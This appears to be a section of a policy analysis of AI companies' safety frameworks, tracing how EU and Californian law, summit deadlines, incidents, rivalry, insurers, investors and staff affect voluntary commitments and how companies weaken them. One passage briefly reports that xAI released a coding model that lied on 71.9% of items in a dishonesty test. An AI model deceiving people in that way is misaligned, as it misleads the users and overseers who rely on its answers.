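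The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers since 2 August 2025. Companies that don't sign the voluntary Code of Practice have to show compliance by other means. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* that signatories of the code's safety chapter must keep a safety framework and send each update to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can therefore know about a framework that rivals and customers have never seen.

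The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists five of the fifteen frontier developers as full signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and TechInformed reports that the company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). Thinking Machines Lab and the seven Chinese developers do not appear on the list.

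Penalties are much larger under EU law than under California's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, restrict a model or order its recall. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. A fine that small can hardly outweigh the expense of a delayed launch, so California's law probably influences companies more through publicity than through its penalties.

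### Frameworks and their deadlines

The largest burst of new safety frameworks came before a deadline with no legal force. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI had released frameworks, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported progress or updated theirs. METR counted three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025, so more than half of the growth came around the Paris summit.

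The deadline did less to improve the contents. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes xAI's document as a draft made up largely of placeholders. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not done everything they had promised.

California's law did not set off a similar burst. Anthropic published a framework written for Senate Bill 53 on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans. But the number of companies with published frameworks did not rise between December 2025 and March 2026. Most large American developers already had a framework, and the law made it harder for them to abandon it,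 which helps the norm last.

It is hard to tell what prompted the final version of xAI's framework in August 2025, because several explanations fit the date. The framework was six months overdue under the Seoul commitments. Researchers at rival companies had criticized xAI over Grok 4 in July. On 31 July, two days before the European duties began, xAI said it would sign the Code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

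Anthropic revised its main framework four times between February and July 2026, so at least one revision was likely to fall near any deadline in that period. The timing of the July revision is therefore only weak evidence that it was a response to the Commission's new power to impose fines, which began in August.

### What happens to the promises

Gallagher argues that Anthropic's voluntary framework contained detailed commitments, while the one it wrote to comply with the Californian law defined levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. If this reading is right, the law bound Anthropic to the vaguer of the two. The law still applies to the voluntary framework in part, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praises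 the law for giving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own rules, but not for loosening them, makes specific rules riskier for any company to publish than vague ones. Such a law helps a norm pass the first of the four checks for a settled norm, wide adoption, but may make it harder to pass the second, specificity.

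Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of companies' frameworks. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each material change. By a strict standard, the reader would miss 64% of the changes. By a lenient one, which accepts a mention of the general kind of commitment without saying how it changed, the reader would miss 30%. Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. By the strict standard, the reader would miss 52% of strengthenings and 70% of weakenings. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

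A Claude model did the first round of coding for these numbers, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu's rules also count a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Still, a third of the weakenings would have to be misclassified for strengthening to be as common as weakening.

California and the EU both require companies to justify revisions to their frameworks, but neither requires a list of what changed. Anthropic has voluntarily published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2. Without such a comparison, a weakened promise may go unnoticed for months. This can slow a norm's collapse, because rivals don't copy a change they haven't seen, but a norm can also look settled while companies are weakening the promises behind it.

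### Does voluntary practice lead to law or delay it?

Wildeford argues that voluntary rules are an early stage of regulation. A few companies write policies, governments gather them into joint commitments, the workable parts become industry practice, and legislators eventually make it compulsory. Aviation safety developed this way over decades.

Frameworks followed this path quickly. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework. The law's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice but that their reporting was inconsistent. CSIS found that bills close to existing industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut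 their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills CSIS compared contains that requirement.

Courts can also give voluntary practices legal force. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Competitors' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, but they don't settle the question. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because it had not supplied its tugs with radios that would have brought a warning, even though few tug companies did so at the time. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a lack of testing by showing that its rivals did not test either. A developer that had acknowledged a danger in a published framework would also find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the danger.

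But someone usually has to be harmed before there can be a lawsuit, and a company that expects its promises to be used against it in court has a reason to promise less. Liability may therefore help spread a practice that others have already defined, but discourage companies from defining one first.

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two voluntary schemes that the US government hoped to build on. A federal standards agency published a cybersecurity framework in 2014. Within three years, a presidential order required federal agencies to use it, and the budget office could cut the technology funds of agencies that used it poorly. Contractors followed, and several states gave companies that met recognized standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, announced in 2012, was supposed to become a statute,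 but the 2015 draft never found a sponsor in Congress.

Liu attributes the difference to money. The government controlled its agencies' budgets and its contractors' orders, but it was not Facebook's customer. The government does buy AI, so it could make a framework a condition of its contracts. Even the successful cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies, twelve years after it appeared.

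The objection to this is that voluntary rules can delay binding ones, because a company can point to its framework and say that no law is necessary. Companies' lobbying only partly supports this, since having a framework evidently does not determine a company's attitude to law. Meta lobbied against Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, before it had a framework, and opposed New York's bill in 2025, after it had published one, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Anthropic, which has the oldest framework, endorsed Senate Bill 53.

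Companies' frameworks gave California legislators a ready-made text, which probably helped a modest law pass but may also have made it look sufficient. Nobody can observe what the state would have enacted if no company had written a framework.

### Incidents

After an accident, every company and government sees the same danger at the same time, and inaction becomes harder to defend. Wildeford mentions a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Three Mile Island had a similar effect on the nuclear industry.

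The AI intrusions of 2026 came too late to prompt some of the year's most important proposals. Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. Illinois had enacted the first compulsory audits on 6 July, five days before the intrusion began.

These proposals followed a demonstration of a model's ability. According to CSIS, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April led an administration hostile to AI regulation to consider reviewing models before release. By June the president had signed an order, though it was only voluntary. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers whose models it could test before release. This practice was new for xAI, and it began without anyone having been harmed.

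Incidents had a clearer effect on disclosure. Anthropic published its own cases nine days after OpenAI's admission, and the Australian government proposed a reporting law 47 days after revealing the breach of its health portal. Europe responded more slowly. Tech Policy Press quotes a European small-business association that called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face intrusion came just before the Commission could fine developers. The association also complained that Europe had met the intrusion with silence. A Commission official said the AI Office intended to continue a constructive dialogue with developers.

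An incident seems to speed up agreement on the practice that visibly failed, especially when the victim is a government, but there is little sign that the 2026 incidents did the same for common tests. The draft order for a standards body stalled weeks after the first intrusions became public, although the incidents may have encouraged the companies to continue without it.

### Rivalry between companies and countries

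Competition should prolong the unsettled period for any practice that delays a product, because a delay is more harmful when a rival can use it to catch up. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

Companies' own explanations support this. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic cited competitors when the company dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

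Gallagher gives examples from three other developers in which a rule met a finished model:

- xAI's final framework forbids the release of a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model at the "High" level for cybersecurity. Critics said its framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods.
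- Google updated its Deep Think mode the same month, and its score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google relied on its published evaluation of the older model, and later said it had done further tests that confirmed the update was safe to launch.

Each company interpreted its rule in a way that let it release its model, and no outside body could settle the dispute before the release. These cases are better evidence that the companies wanted to release than that they were responding to rivals, since a company without competitors would also want to sell its product. The cases also come from an organization that looks for broken promises and would have less reason to report those that were kept.

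Rivalry can also help establish a norm. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had the expertise to notice xAI's missing system card and a competitive reason to mention it. Competition therefore probably speeds the adoption of practices that require few resources and are easy to see, such as publishing a document, but slows the adoption of those that require many resources or that only the company can verify.

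Rivalry between the United States and China has had more mixed effects. CSIS describes federal policy as built around winning an AI race, above all against China. In December 2025 a presidential order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law to override them. Liu notes that the June order limited early access to 30 days out of concern that a longer period might slow American innovation. Yet Congress had dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and three states enacted theirs despite federal opposition.

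Fear of a rival country can also lead a government to intervene. The same administration stopped the distribution of two Anthropic models in June on national security grounds, and China proposed export limits on AI hacking tools in October. Companies in both countries learned that a model's dangerous abilities could affect whether they were allowed to sell it, though neither government was trying to build a norm among developers.

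### How many enter, and from where

In the coordination model, a burst of entrants can destroy a norm, but the record contains no clear case of this. Developers kept publishing frameworks as new companies arrived. The promise to pause did collapse, but Anthropic attributed this to competition in general and to unclear test results, not to a burst of newcomers. Both outcomes loosely fit the model's predictions, since publishing a framework demands little of a developer and pausing demands a lot, although this does not prove that entry was the cause.

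Whether a company has published a framework correlates much more strongly with its home country. Six of the seven American frontier developers are on METR's list of published frameworks, all except Thinking Machines Lab. None of the eight from China and France is on it. Countries differ in many ways, including law, language, customers and the chance that a rival's researcher will complain, and comparing fifteen companies cannot show which of these differences explains the pattern.

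Variety probably matters more than pace, then, and the state laws do little about it. They may also apply to a fast-growing entrant late, because they define a large developer by its revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose a start-up releases one of the world's best models in February 2027 and passes $500 million in revenue that autumn. It becomes a large developer in January 2028, and the Illinois audit duty begins 90 days later, about 14 months after the release. Until January 2028, California requires a short report on each new model but not a framework or the results of the start-up's risk assessments. Open models may match a closed model's abilities in much less than 14 months.

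### Customers, insurers, investors and staff

Customers could shorten the unsettled period by refusing to buy from companies that don't follow a practice, but there is little evidence that they have done this for safety frameworks. Where customers are located may matter more than what they prefer. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few companies could afford to avoid all three. A developer that has to write a framework for those states has little reason to apply a looser one elsewhere.

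Insurers could do more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from the fact that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer is worth $20 billion, and a $500 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point. On average, the precaution would save society $1 billion but the company only $200 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it. If an insurer covered the whole loss and could confirm that the precaution was in place, it could lower the premium by up to $1 billion, which would more than cover the precaution's cost.

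If the insurer can't check how careful the company is, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and the company has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard, and that it has large potential to reduce harm in AI because developers are racing for market share and one company's disaster would damage them all.

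Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. Insurance policies usually exclude catastrophes, so a government would have to require developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a single specialized insurer that they might own jointly. It would also have to bar each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research but would gain from a larger market. The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer is an encouraging precedent, but it could compare plants with similar designs. An AI insurer would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

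Investors are more likely to prolong the unsettled period than to shorten it. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that those who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety rules that reduce their returns, and that even a company founded with safety in mind therefore has to behave like one that maximizes profit. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is consistent with this argument, but neither Karnofsky nor Kaplan said that investors had demanded the retreat.

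Staff can get a rule adopted quickly, but they may not be able to keep it in place. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that it later fired workers who protested against a contract with Israel and, in early 2025, removed the promise, citing competition and world politics. The rule had lasted more than six years, longer than any AI safety framework has existed, but the company dropped it when its circumstances changed.

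Former employees can influence a company from outside. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was lead author on the January 2026 proposal for audits of frontier developers. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, was among the critics who found the company's rule on GPT-5.3-Codex clear. Unlike most outsiders, they know how such rules work in practice, but they can no longer see whether the company follows them.

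New laws may help employees who stay. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns, give employees who raise them monthly updates, and report to directors every quarter. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers. If staff pressure matters, companies should find it harder in Illinois to break their own rules unnoticed, but the law is too new to check this.

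### The factors compared

In the table, strong evidence would mean that the timing fits and that the main alternative explanations do not. No factor meets that standard.

| Factor | Expected effect | Evidence | Strength | What cannot be separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public deadline | Shortens | Five companies released frameworks around the Paris summit | Moderate | The deadline, government attention, and the willingness of companies that signed |
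| Legal duty to publish | Shortens | Anthropic published 13 days before California's law took effect; the number of publishers did not rise | Moderate for one company's timing, weak for adoption | For xAI: European law, rivals' criticism and an overdue pledge |
| Compulsory audits | Shortens, by exposing broken rules | Illinois begins in 2028 | Untested | Nothing to compare yet |
| Liability | Spreads defined practices, discourages new promises | Legal argument from a 1932 case | Weak | Fear of lawsuits and fear of bad publicity |
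| Incidents | Shortens | Faster disclosure and an Australian bill, but audits and the standards plan came first | Moderate for notification, weak for shared tests | The intrusions and the earlier alarm over Mythos Preview |
| Rivalry between companies | Prolongs costly practices, may speed cheap ones | Anthropic's stated reasons; disputed releases at three other developers | Moderate | Rivalry, unclear tests and the ordinary wish to sell |
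| Rivalry between the US and China | Either | Federal opposition to state laws, but also export controls | Weak | Rivalry, party politics and fear of cyberattacks |
| Many entrants at once | Prolongs | Publishing survived; the promise to pause did not | Weak | Entry and competition among existing developers |
| Entrants from different countries | Prolongs | Frameworks at six of seven American developers and none of the other eight | Moderate as a pattern, weak as a cause | Home law, customers, language and peer criticism |
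| Customers | Shortens | Three states with about 40% of the US market have similar laws | Weak | Customers' wishes and legal duties |
| Insurers | Shortens if they can check precautions | Nuclear precedent and economic theory | Untested for AI | In the nuclear case: insurer, regulator and peers |
| Investors | Prolongs | Argument about the need for capital | Weak | Investors' demands and managers' own ambitions |
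| Staff | Shortens adoption, protects it less well | Google's weapons promise, 2018 to 2025; public criticism of xAI | Weak to moderate | Staff pressure and wider public protest |
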